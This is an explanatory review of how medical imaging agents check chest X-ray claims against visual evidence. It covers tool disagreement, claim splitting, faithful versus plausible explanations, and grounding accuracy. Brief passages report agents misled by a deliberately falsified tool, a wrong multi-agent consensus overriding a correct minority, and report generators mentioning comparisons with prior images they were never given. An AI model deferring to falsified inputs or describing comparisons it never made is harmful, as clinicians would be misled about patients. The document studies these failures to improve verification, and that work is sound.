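# Checking medical AI claims against supporting and refuting image evidence

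## What is checked, and the three questions a check can answer

Most software that reads medical images has come as separate models that each do one job, such as estimating the probability of a disease, outlining the organs or drafting a report. In a medical imaging agent, a language model receives a question about an image, chooses which of these models to run as tools, reads their output and writes the answer. The tools make mistakes, and two of them sometimes give incompatible readings of the same image. Several research groups have therefore added a check that compares a diagnostic claim with what is visible in the image before the agent relies on the claim. Most of the published work concerns chest X-rays, which doctors order more often than any other imaging examination, according to *X-Ragent* (2026).

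A claim is one statement about one image that can be true or false, such as "there is a left pleural effusion" (fluid between the left lung and the chest wall). Supporting evidence is a visible sign that makes the claim more probable. Refuting evidence is a sign that makes it less probable, or the absence of a sign expected if the claim were true. *CXRAgent* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. A blunted costophrenic angle (the normally sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs) supports a claim of pleural effusion, and a heart of normal width relative to the chest refutes a claim of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The agent described in the paper includes a validator, which weighs such evidence and attaches a confidence to each claim.

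### How an imaging agent reaches an answer

*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because it is open-source and later systems are often compared with it. It gives GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, a set of chest X-ray tools. A classifier returns probabilities for 18 findings, segmenters outline anatomy, a grounding model draws a box around the part of the image that matches a phrase, and a report generator drafts the radiologist's text. Two vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, answer free-form questions. GPT-4o works in a loop. It reads the question and the contents of its memory, decides what is missing, calls a tool and adds the result to memory. The loop ends when GPT-4o can answer, needs something from the user, or reaches a time limit. GPT-4o is not trained for this task and relies on a description of each tool's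 inputs, outputs and capabilities.

One exchange in the paper shows how little information passes between the models. A user asks for the main disease in an X-ray, marked on the image. GPT-4o calls the classifier, which returns 95% for effusion and 86% for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). It takes the higher number and sends the phrase "pleural effusion" to the grounding model, which returns the coordinates of a box low on the patient's right side. The agent then displays the box and answers that the X-ray "shows clear signs of pleural effusion". Even in this illustration, which is presumably a tidy one, the phrase "clear signs" came from GPT-4o, because the other two models had returned only percentages and coordinates.

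Some newer agents get more information from their tools. The tools in *CXReasonAgent* (2026) return measurements, the corresponding diagnostic criteria, and annotated images. *RadAgent* (2026) extends the general design from X-rays to chest CT.

### Two tools, one radiograph

Fallahpour and colleagues describe a case from Eurorad, a European database of radiology case reports, in which the question was what kind of tube the X-ray showed. GPT-4o on its own answered that it was an endotracheal tube, a breathing tube in the windpipe, because of its central position. The MedRAX agent ran several tools, which disagreed. Output from LLaVA-Med, one of the vision-language models, suggested that it was not a chest tube, while the report generator and other question-answering output suggested that it was. MedRAX correctly answered "chest tube".

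The paper credits systematic reasoning for this, but MedRAX could also have gone with the answer most of its tools gave, and one success isn't enough to tell which it did. The paper also acknowledges that MedRAX sometimes struggles with contradictory outputs, particularly when a classifier and a segmenter disagree about subtle patterns. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a small pilot, found that language models given a deliberately falsified tool were between 5.6 and 75 percentage points less accurate than the same models with no tool, though only the drops for the two weakest models were statistically significant.

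The instructions in *RadAgent* warn the language model that individual tools err, and ask it to answer from the consensus of all the tools it used. This is close to taking a vote, which treats the tools as independent, but tools are often trained on the same data. MedRAX's classifier and grounding model, for example, share two public training collections, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. If the labels in a shared collection are systematically wrong, both tools can inherit the error, and their agreement then adds very little evidence.

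Language models given shared evidence show the same pattern. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, tested 34 models on 169 text-only radiology questions, with and without a shared report of retrieved evidence. The report raised the median share of models choosing the most popular answer from 85% to 97%, and the average share of models that were correct from 74% to 81%. But on 11 of the questions, agreement on a wrong answer increased.

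When two tools disagree, a vote ends in a tie that the language model has to break. Huai, Yang and Li (2026) give an example in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*. Their agent consulted two vision-language models, MedGemma and Lingshu, about the same chest X-ray. MedGemma gave the correct answer without a justification, while Lingshu gave a wrong answer with a detailed one. A plain agent that read both chose Lingshu's answer, probably because its analysis was more detailed, according to Huai, Yang and Li.

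When the two tools conflicted and one of them was right, that plain agent picked the right one 54.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. MedRAX's method, with the same language model and tools, reached 57.5%, and adding the untrained language model's own answer lowered the figure to 46.6%. Huai and colleagues then trained the agent by trial and reward to learn which tool to trust on which type of question. This raised the figure to 63.8%, but the agent still chose wrongly in more than a third of the conflicts.

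Larger language models resolve more disagreements between tools. In *RadAgents* (2025), a separate chest X-ray system despite the similar name, tools disagreed in 38 of 100 test cases. The model that did the final synthesis resolved 10 of these at its smallest size (4 billion parameters), 17 at the middle size and 23 at the largest (30 billion). All three sizes are small by current standards, so larger models may resolve many more.

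More discussion of the tools' outputs is a poor substitute for re-examining the image. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used an automated auditor to examine 14,400 cases in which several medical agents conferred before answering. In 98% of the cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the source evidence, and in about 5%, a wrong consensus overrode a correct minority. The auditor was somewhat stricter than the human experts who validated it, so the true rates may be lower.

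### Three questions

Going back to the image can mean different things, and the literature often runs them together. When a system makes a claim and marks a region, there are three questions to ask:

1. Is the claim true of the patient? Only something beyond this one picture can settle that for certain, such as a CT scan or the fluid that comes out through a needle.
2. Does the marked region show the sign it is supposed to show? A radiologist can usually answer this by looking.
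3. Did that region drive the model's output? Looking at the picture does not help. The usual approach is to cover or alter the region and see whether the output changes.

The answers can differ. Suppose a patient has a broken sixth rib, and a tool outputs "rib fracture" with a box around the eighth rib, which is intact. The claim is true, but the boxed region shows no fracture. A benchmark that scores only the claim would give this output full marks, even though a clinician who looks at the box may well dismiss a real fracture.

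The box can also mark a costophrenic angle that really is blunted, but in a patient who has no fluid there, because an old infection scarred the lining of the lung. The region shows the sign that the system attributes to it, and that sign makes an effusion more probable, but the claim that there is an effusion is false. Reading the image more carefully cannot fix this, because the image does not fully determine what is wrong with the patient. The claim would be true if it were worded "blunted angle here" instead of "effusion here", so a check has to keep the sign and the diagnosis separate.

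A region can also drive the output without showing the finding it is supposed to show. A fold of skin on a bedside X-ray can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. Suppose a classifier outputs "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) for a patient who doesn't have one, the system marks a skin fold, and covering the fold makes the output disappear. The system has correctly marked the region the classifier used, even though that region doesn't show a pneumothorax. This explanation is useful to an engineer because it accurately identifies what caused the mistake.

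The most awkward case is a true claim with a correct region that the model never used. For example, suppose a patient with a pneumothorax already has a chest drain in place to treat it. The classifier has learned from thousands of images in which drains and pneumothoraces occur together, and it outputs "pneumothorax" because of the drain. A separate grounding model then draws a box around the edge of the collapsed lung. A radiologist would agree with both the claim and the box. The next patient has a pneumothorax but no drain yet, and the classifier misses it. Someone who cares only about the first patient could reasonably ignore the shortcut, since it did no harm on that image, but it matters to anyone who takes the first answer as a reason to trust the second.

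In MedRAX's effusion exchange, one network produced the 95% figure and another drew the box, so even a perfect box would not show what the first network based that figure on.

Vision-language models can take a different shortcut, through the text. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) notes that a model can learn that certain phrasings of a question almost always go with "yes" in chest X-ray datasets, and never locate the finding. There is some direct evidence that models often do not use the marked regions. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that, when a mask covered the marked region on images that contained the finding, the models that used images changed only about 20% to 28% of their correct answers. Some of that stability is legitimate, since human readers who judged the same masked images could also often answer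 from what remained, and the models' rates fell between those of the individual readers. An unchanged answer may therefore indicate a shortcut, but it does not prove one.

In an agent, asking what drove the output requires specifying which output. Pixels somewhere in the image caused the classifier's 95%, but the immediate cause of the agent's final sentence was the text "95%". If a validator checks the claim between these two steps, its verdict is a third output, which may depend on the image region or only on the wording of the claim.

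### Plausible and faithful

Before agents, visual evidence from a medical AI system was usually a heatmap, a coloured overlay computed from a single model that highlights the parts of the image said to have contributed to the model's output. A heatmap shows what the model used, but to a doctor it looks like it shows where the disease is. Much of the confusion between these two questions began with heatmaps.

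The standard terms for this difference come from research on natural language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. In the drain example, the box around the collapsed lung is a highly plausible explanation of the classifier's output but an unfaithful one.

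A common way to score a heatmap or box is to have a radiologist outline the abnormality and compute the overlap, often as the area the two markings share divided by the total area they cover. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2026), treats this as a measure of plausibility and lists fidelity, its word for faithfulness, as a separate criterion. The two are separate because the radiologist's outline records where the abnormality is and would be the same whichever model was being tested.

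Their case study compared two heatmap methods, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, using one lesion detector on 150 synthetic mammograms. Ablation CAM's heatmaps overlapped the true lesions significantly better. Because the detector was the same throughout, the difference in overlap came from how the methods drew their maps, not from how the detector worked.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation has to work for wrong outputs as well as right ones. When a model errs because of a skin fold, a faithful heatmap should highlight the fold, but it would then score poorly against the radiologist's outline.

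Overlap can still be evidence about the model. If a method that draws only on the model's internal workings highlights lesions far more often than chance, the model presumably carries some information about where lesions are, but it may not have used that information for this output. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests overlap and use separately, by comparing heatmaps with radiologists' marks and by covering small patches of the image to see which ones change the output. Every vision-language model in that audit failed at least one test. The ordinary chest X-ray classifiers used as controls passed them all, so the tests were not impossible to pass.

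Better decisions by doctors do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The imaging equivalent would be a heatmap that falls on the lungs after correct outputs and on the border of the film after incorrect ones. Doctors would soon learn to disregard outputs with a heatmap on the border, and their accuracy would improve, although neither kind of heatmap showed how the model worked.

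Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be strictly faithful, since explanations have to simplify. They call instead for grading how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, and for particular kinds of input. For a chest X-ray tool, that might mean reporting how often its effusion output changes when someone covers the marked region, with separate figures for large and small effusions.

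## Stating the claim and the signs that would support or refute it

Suppose a report generator writes this about a chest X-ray: "Small left pleural effusion, possibly larger than before, with adjacent atelectasis or pneumonia. No pneumothorax." A reader has to split this into separate claims before checking it against the image, because the effusion may be real even if it has not grown.

### Splitting a report into single claims

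A complete claim has five parts: the finding, whether it is present or absent, its side and site, its severity, and how certain the writer was. In the example, the first claim is that a small effusion is present on the left. The writer states this without hedging, since "possibly" applies only to the growth. In *Interpretable Medical Image Visual Question Answering via Multi-Modal Relationship Graph Learning*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2023) used similar parts to build a collection of 297,723 questions and answers about chest X-rays. The questions cover abnormality, presence, location, level, type and the view from which the image was taken.

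The phrase "atelectasis or pneumonia" is harder to split. It is true if either condition is present, so two separate claims would each assert more than the tool did. It is safest to keep such a phrase as one claim with two alternatives. Phrases with "or" are common in radiology reports. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) extracted the hedging phrases from 1,473 chest X-ray reports and found that "or" was the most common, with 373 uses against 239 for "likely".

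The oldest established method is a labeller, a program that reduces a report to a fixed list of labels. The labeller in *CheXpert* (2019) uses hand-written rules to find mentions of a condition and detect whether each is negated or uncertain. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained CheXbert, a language model, on the output of those rules and then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled. It marks each of 13 observations as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. CheXbert scored 0.798 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.743 for the rules and 0.805 for a radiologist.

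Smit and colleagues give two examples of the rules' errors: they marked the fracture as present in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", and they missed the hedge in "cannot be entirely excluded". A language model trained only on the rules' output got both right. Missing detail in the labels is a larger problem for checking claims. "Pleural effusion: positive" doesn't specify a side, so a tool that reports the fluid on the wrong side gets the same label as one that reports it on the correct side. The "uncertain" label also doesn't show how uncertain a finding is, and *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) points out that the CheXpert labeller gives no probability even when it recognises a hedge.

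Rabaey and colleagues tried to supply those degrees. They had four language models make 34,440 pairwise comparisons of 42 hedging phrases, ranked the phrases from "less likely" to "most likely", and converted each rank to a probability. Six doctors agreed with the ranking on an average of 78% of test pairs (range 66% to 86%), so the probabilities are rough. A report generator trained on radiologists' text may also write "possible effusion" partly out of habit. In *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of clinicians' step-by-step readings, readers hedged 74.4% of the time about pleural effusion but only 47.7% about pneumothorax. A validator should therefore record the hedge and check the claim without it.

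The fact-checker that Mahmood, Machado Reyes and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fact-Checking of AI-Generated Reports* classifies whole sentences as real or fake, without splitting them into separate findings. Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports* that one false finding can cause a compound sentence to be rejected, and correction then removes the true findings along with the false one. Their newer version converts each sentence into short patterns made up of a yes or no, a standard name for the finding and a location. The conversion is wrong about 3% of the time, mostly over negation. Negation errors are serious because they turn the claim into its opposite, so the validator checks the wrong claim.

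*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "moderate pulmonary edema on the right" becomes "yes, pulmonary edema, right lung". This format omits the severity and has no place for expressions of uncertainty. The checker correctly separated real from fake findings 90% to 94% of the time on four datasets, compared with 78% to 84% for the sentence-based version. But the researchers used a program to create the fakes by reversing a finding, changing its location or replacing it with another. The test did not include errors of severity or omitted findings.

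*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) introduced a report generator of the same name and RadFact, a scoring method that keeps claims as sentences. GPT-4 first rewrites each report as a list of sentences with at most one finding each. A second language model then decides whether the radiologist's report implies each generated sentence, and checks the radiologist's sentences against the generated report to find omissions. "Bilateral pleural effusions" implies a left effusion, for example, but not the reverse. The radiologists' reports implied 52.9% of MAIRA-2's sentences on a standard test set. RadFact can grade a tool this way, but it compares text with text. It therefore cannot check a claim about a new patient who has no radiologist's report yet, although its splitting step can still be reused.

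That step handles lists of negatives well, splitting "No lobar consolidation, effusion, or pneumothorax" into three sentences. It deletes hedged diagnoses, because Bannur and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to leave out clinical speculation. This removed more than 96% of the mentions of pneumonia from their validation reports. The deletion is defensible, since pneumonia is an interpretation of what is visible, but a validator that split claims this way would almost never check for pneumonia, one of the diagnoses that matter most for treatment. The instructions also exclude comments on technical quality, and one of their worked examples omits the fact that the patient was upright. A validator needs that fact to judge whether a missing sign counts against a claim.

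*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), which evaluates an automatic judge of report accuracy, uses a more conservative splitting prompt. The prompt requires negation and uncertainty words to stay exactly as written, keeps side, severity, size and comparison attached to their finding, and forbids any inference. It is probably the better starting point for a validator, with the technical remarks kept in a separate list.

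### What one image can settle

Once the claims are separate, some of them turn out to be beyond the reach of a single image.

- **A visible finding**, such as "the left costophrenic angle is blunted". The image can usually settle this, and the validator can return "supported" or "refuted". "Left pleural effusion" is a diagnosis, so the image can at most make it very probable.
- **A measurement**, such as "the heart is 55% as wide as the chest". The image settles the ratio but not always its meaning. In a bedside X-ray the beam usually enters from the front, which makes the heart look larger than it is. The validator should return the number together with the view.
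- **A negative finding**, such as "no pneumothorax". The image can settle this only if the whole region is in view and the finding would have shown up. Bannur and colleagues' annotation rules require no box for a negative sentence, which is reasonable, but it leaves a reader with nothing to inspect. A validator could return the region it searched.
- **A change**, such as "larger than before". This needs the earlier image, and without it the validator should return "undetermined".
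- **A cause**, such as "effusion due to heart failure". An enlarged heart makes this more probable, but the answer may depend on blood tests, the patient's history or a sample of the fluid. The validator can check the effusion and the heart size, and should leave the causal link undetermined.

Claims of change need particular care because tools make them without comparing anything. Bannur and colleagues tested an early version of MAIRA-2 on patients who had a previous X-ray, and 85.6% of its reports mentioned a comparison. When the researchers withheld the previous image and report, 72.9% still did. When they also removed the section listing the previous studies the radiologist consulted, the figure fell to 38.6%.

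"Undetermined" is different from low confidence and should come with a reason, such as "no earlier image". Lou and colleagues' validator gives a "low" rating both when the image contradicts a claim and when it merely lacks supporting signs. A low rating prompts their agent to try another tool. This makes sense if the first tool made a mistake, but a second tool that reads the same image cannot recover information that the image does not contain.

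### Three ways to refute a claim

Evidence can count against a claim because an expected sign is missing, because a sign does not fit the claim, or because another diagnosis better explains a sign that fits the claim. Lou and colleagues' definition of refuting evidence covers missing and contradictory signs, but not rival diagnoses.

The validator needs a list of expected signs to notice when one is missing. Rabaey and colleagues worked with experts to compile such lists for 14 common chest diagnoses, including the findings that accompany each diagnosis more than 80% of the time. They used the lists to fill gaps in written reports. When a report states a diagnosis, their method adds the accompanying findings as though the radiologist had mentioned them. A validator should use the lists only to decide what to look for, because findings inferred from a diagnosis are not evidence for it.

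A similar circularity is easy to introduce by accident. Lou and colleagues give "fluid in the pleura" as an example of evidence for pleural effusion, but that is what pleural effusion means. A useful sign is one that a person could describe before making the diagnosis.

A sign that contradicts a claim is often more decisive than the absence of a supporting sign. For example, a skin fold can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. If the lung's blood vessels continue past the line all the way to the chest wall, the line is very unlikely to be the edge of the lung, and the claim of pneumothorax loses its main support. Similarly, on an upright film, a clearly visible left diaphragm with normal lung down to the base would count strongly against a claim of a large left effusion.

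A rival diagnosis can weaken a claim without contradicting it. For example, a white area at the base of the left lung is consistent with an effusion. But if the heart has shifted towards the white area, a collapsed lower lobe is a better explanation, because collapse pulls the heart towards it, while a large effusion tends to push the heart away. There may still be an effusion, since the two often occur together, but the white area alone is no longer good evidence of one.

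### When a missing sign counts

A missing sign counts against a claim only to the extent that the sign would have been visible if the claim were true. For pleural effusion, visibility depends on the patient's position. When a patient sits or stands, free fluid runs to the bottom of the pleural space, blunts the costophrenic angle and forms a curved upper edge called a meniscus. A common rule of thumb in radiology is that blunting appears on a frontal view with about 200 millilitres of fluid, while a side view can show perhaps 50, because the fluid collects first at the back.

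Many of the sickest patients are X-rayed lying on their backs. Pleural fluid then spreads in a layer behind the lung, and the beam passes through it from front to back. The fluid appears as a faint, even haze, with the lung's vessels still visible through it. The costophrenic angle can stay sharp, and a small effusion may not be visible.

A sharp left angle on an upright frontal film is good evidence against a moderate effusion but weak evidence against a small one. On a supine film, taken with the patient lying face up, it is weak evidence against either. Before a validator counts a missing sign as evidence against an effusion, it must establish that the relevant area is in view and that an effusion of the claimed size would have produced the sign in that position. A marker on the film or the image file's header may record the position. If neither does, the validator should treat the missing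 sign as uninformative.

*CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) describes a system that splits generated reports into claims and compares them with a table that an image classifier fills in. For each of 14 labels, the table holds "present" or "absent" and one representative point in the image. A language model then removes the claims that the table does not support. On reports from MedGemma, precision for pleural effusion (the share of reported effusions that were real) rose from 0.176 to 0.376, but recall (the share of real effusions that the reports mentioned) fell from 0.441 to 0.223. The test set had 444 effusions, so the filtered reports contained about 750 fewer false claims of effusion, but also nearly 100 fewer correct ones, a loss of about half. The classifier may have missed many of those effusions, but the table also had no way to record that a film could not show the finding.

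Blanks cause a related problem when the checker reads a description instead of the image. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, had one model fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray and another judge a report sentence from the checklist alone. Some sentences correctly said "no pleural effusion" when the checklist did not mention effusion. The eight checking models tested accepted from 1% to 97% of such sentences, depending on the model.

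When every unmentioned finding was entered as absent, seven of the eight models accepted at least 97% of the correct negative sentences, but also about 90% or more of the incorrect ones. Vosoughi and colleagues took their labels from reports and not from a fresh reading of the images, so "correct" here means consistent with the report. Even so, the result is a good reason to keep separate entries for signs that the validator looked for and did not find, signs that the film could not show, and signs that nobody looked for.

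The wording of a finding helps a little to show that someone saw the structure it describes. The list of single-finding sentences in *RadSEM* (2026), a method for comparing reports finding by finding, includes "Left costophrenic angle is sharply demarcated". Someone has to have seen the angle to call it sharp, so this wording is better than "no blunting of the left costophrenic angle", which could be a careless description of a film that cuts the angle off.

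### The signs of a left pleural effusion

The table applies these rules to the running case, where a tool reported "left pleural effusion". It covers the common signs, and a radiologist would need to review and extend it before anyone uses it in practice.

| Sign | Bearing on the claim | When it tells little |
|---|---|---|
| Blunted left costophrenic angle | For | Old scarring or a flattened diaphragm can also blunt the angle |
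| Curved upper edge that rises towards the chest wall | Strongly for | Its absence means little if the patient is supine or the effusion is small |
| Hidden outline of the left diaphragm | For | Collapse or pneumonia in the lower lobe hides it too, as can a large heart on a bedside film |
| Even haze over the left lung, with vessels visible through it | For, on a supine film | The patient is rotated, or there is fluid on both sides and so no clear lung for comparison |
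| Wide gap between the stomach's gas bubble and the base of the left lung | For, since fluid can collect under the lung | The bubble is not visible, or the patient is supine |
| Sharp left costophrenic angle on a frontal view | Against | The patient is supine, the effusion is small, or the fluid is under the lung |
| Sharp angles at the back on an upright side view | More strongly against | The view is poor, or one side hides the other |
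| Heart shifted towards the white area | Against effusion as the only explanation | The patient is rotated, or has both collapse and effusion |
| Air-filled airways visible inside the white area | Against effusion as the only explanation | Pneumonia and effusion are both present |

Most supporting signs have another possible cause. Lou and colleagues require that visual evidence "correspond unambiguously to the proposed abnormality". A blunted angle, their own example for effusion, would not strictly meet this requirement. Accepting ambiguous signs and giving each one a weight is more realistic.

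### Evidence for and against the rivals

A validator that receives only the claim "left pleural effusion" can find support for it without checking for lung collapse. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which is designed to avoid this problem. Most decision-support software recommends an answer and may explain it. Evaluative AI instead lets a person choose a hypothesis and then provides the evidence for and against it. The person can also ask what favours one hypothesis over another. The software may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend any of them.

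In the running example, a hidden diaphragm is evidence for both effusion and collapse, so it does little to distinguish them. A curved upper edge favours effusion, and a heart shifted towards the white area favours collapse. Comparing the two diagnoses shows the reader which signs to look for next, which a list of evidence for effusion alone would not do.

The idea has been applied to medical images, but not yet widely. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool for pictures of skin lesions that uses visual concepts to show the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) counted only three studies in any field that had applied Miller's framework directly. One controlled comparison, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), found that people who received evidence for each hypothesis relied more on that evidence and less on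 their own background knowledge than people who received a recommendation or an explanation alone. This reliance is useful if the evidence is right, but it makes a wrongly reported sign more dangerous.

Miller's framework depends on a person to decide what to compare. In an agent, a language model usually reads the evidence, and it may never check for collapse if the tool reports an effusion. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which alternative diagnoses to compare with each claim. For a left pleural effusion, a sensible minimum would be lower-lobe collapse, pneumonia and old pleural scarring.

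## Finding and measuring the image regions

A validator that has a list of signs must also find where each one would appear in the image. A blunted left costophrenic angle, for example, would appear in a small area at the lower outer corner of the left lung. Some tools find this area by outlining the anatomy, and others search for an abnormality that the user describes. The choice matters most for refuting evidence, because a model that searches for "left pleural effusion" has no correct region to mark in a patient without one. The lower left lung is there whether or not the patient has an effusion, so an outline of it can show which area the validator checked and found clear.

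### Ways to mark a place

An anatomical segmenter takes an X-ray and returns a mask for each structure it recognises, such as the heart, a lung or a rib. A mask is the set of pixels that belong to the structure. The agent in *X-Ragent* uses CXAS, a segmenter for chest X-rays, to get a structure's mask and the smallest upright rectangle that contains it. Segmenters are most likely to fail where disease hides the anatomy. Fluid at the base of a lung is about as white as the diaphragm beneath it, so a lung mask may stop at the top of the fluid and leave out the angle that the validator needs to inspect.

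BiomedParse takes an image and a phrase, such as "pleural effusion", and returns a mask of whatever matches the phrase. X-Ragent uses it to segment abnormalities. If the phrase names something that is not in the image, the mask should be empty. A tool that always returns its best match will produce false evidence in that case.

MedSAM also produces masks, but its usual prompt is a box, so a person or another model has to find the region first. If the box is on the wrong lung, MedSAM will outline something in the wrong lung. *AURA* (Fathi, Kumar and Arbel, 2025) describes an agent that uses MedSAM for anatomy and the report generator MAIRA-2 for findings. The paper measures how well the agent edits images, but not how accurately it locates anatomy or findings. X-Ragent's evaluation doesn't measure location accuracy either.

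A phrase grounding model, like the one in MedRAX, returns zero or more boxes for a phrase. Grounded report generation needs only the image and returns a report with boxes attached to the sentences. MAIRA-2 can do both. Both methods depend on the wording, since "basal opacity" and "small effusion" may produce different boxes on the same image.

The simplest option is to ask a general-purpose VLM for the coordinates of a box. The model nearly always supplies one, so a poor box is hard to recognise. The agent can then crop the image to the box, enlarge the crop and look again. This can show detail that a VLM loses when it shrinks the whole film to its input size, but the crop will be wrong if the box is.

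### Scoring a region

The usual overlap score is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 when the regions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a general text on vision-language models, gives 0.5 as the common threshold for counting a box as correct. Measured in pixels, recall is the share of the true region that the box covers, and precision is the share of the box that lies inside the true region.

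Suppose a model draws a box of 100 by 100 pixels around a lesion of 20 by 20. The box covers 10,000 pixels and the lesion 400, so recall is 400/400 = 1, precision is 400/10,000 = 0.04, and IoU is also 0.04. If the sizes are reversed, with a 20 by 20 box inside a 100 by 100 lesion, IoU is still 0.04, but precision is 1 and recall is 0.04. The large box would be of some help to a radiologist looking for a missed lesion. A validator also needs high recall to report that a sign is absent, because the sign could be in the part of the region that the box left out.

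The same position error lowers IoU more for small targets than for large ones. If a box is the right size but sits 10 pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 0.82 for a 100 by 100 pixel lesion but 0.33 for a 20 by 20 pixel lesion, which counts as a miss.

Many papers calculate precision and recall over boxes instead of pixels. Precision is then the share of predicted boxes that have an IoU of at least 0.5 with a true box, and recall is the share of true boxes that have an IoU of at least 0.5 with a predicted box. The 100 by 100 box around the small lesion covers every pixel of the lesion, so its recall is 1 over pixels but 0 over boxes. Readers therefore have to check which version a paper uses.

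The pointing game is more lenient. It checks only whether the strongest pixel of a heatmap falls inside the true region. It suits a question such as "which lung?", but it can't show whether the model found the region's edges.

### How accurately current models find things

In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models 418 requests such as "Locate the liver" on images from SLAKE, a public collection of several types of scan. They ran the newest models in July 2026. For each model, 56 requests named a side and produced a readable box, and the last column counts how many of those boxes were on the wrong side of the image.

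| Model | Mean IoU | Boxes with IoU of 0.5 or more | Mean IoU, smallest quarter of targets | Mean IoU, largest quarter | Wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.24 | 17.9% | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.20 | 18.2% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.16 | 6.9% | 0.03 | 0.31 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 3.6% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 5% |
| Fixed box in the centre | 0.10 | 2.6% | not given | not given | not given |

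Medical training alone did not help. MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version had a mean IoU of 0.05, and none of its boxes reached 0.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf model clearly beats a fixed box in the middle of the image. That is fair for most of the models, but GPT-5.5's mean overlap is more than double the fixed box's. GPT-5.5 is weak on small targets, such as a costophrenic angle.

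Left-right errors are worse for a validator than a low average score. If a model is asked for the left costophrenic angle but draws a box around the healthy right one, the validator will record a sharp angle as evidence against an effusion that is really there. GPT-5.1 chose the wrong side more than half the time, so it can probably tell the two sides apart but takes "left" to mean the left of the image, which by radiological convention is the patient's right. If so, phrasing the request in terms of the image's left and right might fix much of the problem.

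Chen and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL, in three ways. After training on answers alone, it stopped producing boxes and answered with text such as "Left Lung" instead. When the researchers added examples with randomly shuffled boxes, it produced a correctly formatted box every time, but the mean IoU was 0.02, which shows that output in the right format can contain almost no information about location. When about 15% of the examples had correct boxes, it reached a mean IoU of 0.36 on images it had not seen in training, better than any of the untrained models.

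Organs are easier to define than abnormalities. *LoFi* (Kang, Yang and Li, 2026) tested phrase grounding on 1,238 phrases from PadChest-GR, a set of chest X-rays with boxes for the findings in each report. MAIRA-2, which had trained on other images from the same set, had a precision of 40% and a recall of 28% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Kang and colleagues attribute the low recall to cautious box predictions. RadVLM had only 28% precision and 31% recall, even though it had seen the test images in training.

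Models that had not trained on PadChest-GR did far worse. MedGemma's precision and recall were both about 2%. But when Kang and colleagues showed it 40 labelled examples from similar X-rays before each request, both rose to about 25%, with no change to the model. Part of the original failure must therefore have come from drawing boxes of a different size than the annotators do, not from missing the finding. Some of the improvement could also come from the examples showing where a finding usually appears.

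A model's score on one dataset is a poor guide to its score on another. *Enhancing Medical Visual Grounding via Knowledge-guided Spatial Prompts* (2026) reports a mean IoU of 34% for MedRPG, a phrase grounding model, on a dataset with imprecise report wording, and treats that as a weak result. Kang and colleagues measured MedRPG's precision at 2% on PadChest-GR. However, systems trained for the task reach similar scores on several tests. *CheXGround* (2026) describes a model with separate internal representations for each anatomical region, and reports a rise in mean IoU for abnormalities from 25.5% to 35.5%.

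The gap between models and radiologists is clearest in *Beyond Diagnosis*, by Gosai, Kavishwar and McNamara (2025). They laid a grid over chest X-rays from CheXlocalize, a dataset in which radiologists had outlined the findings, and asked models for the coordinates of each finding. Across nine findings, GPT-5 was right an average of 49.7% of the time and MedGemma 17.7%, compared with 59.9% for an older type of network built for the task and 80.1% for radiologists. This measure seems closer to pointing-game accuracy than to IoU, so these results aren't comparable with the figures above.

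A validator also has to do more than find roughly the right place. *CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 VLMs on detecting a lesion, judging and correcting its outline, and then describing its attributes. The models were adequate only at detection, and their accuracy fell steeply on the later tasks, which a validator depends on to decide whether an angle is blunted or merely faint.

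### Cropping to look again

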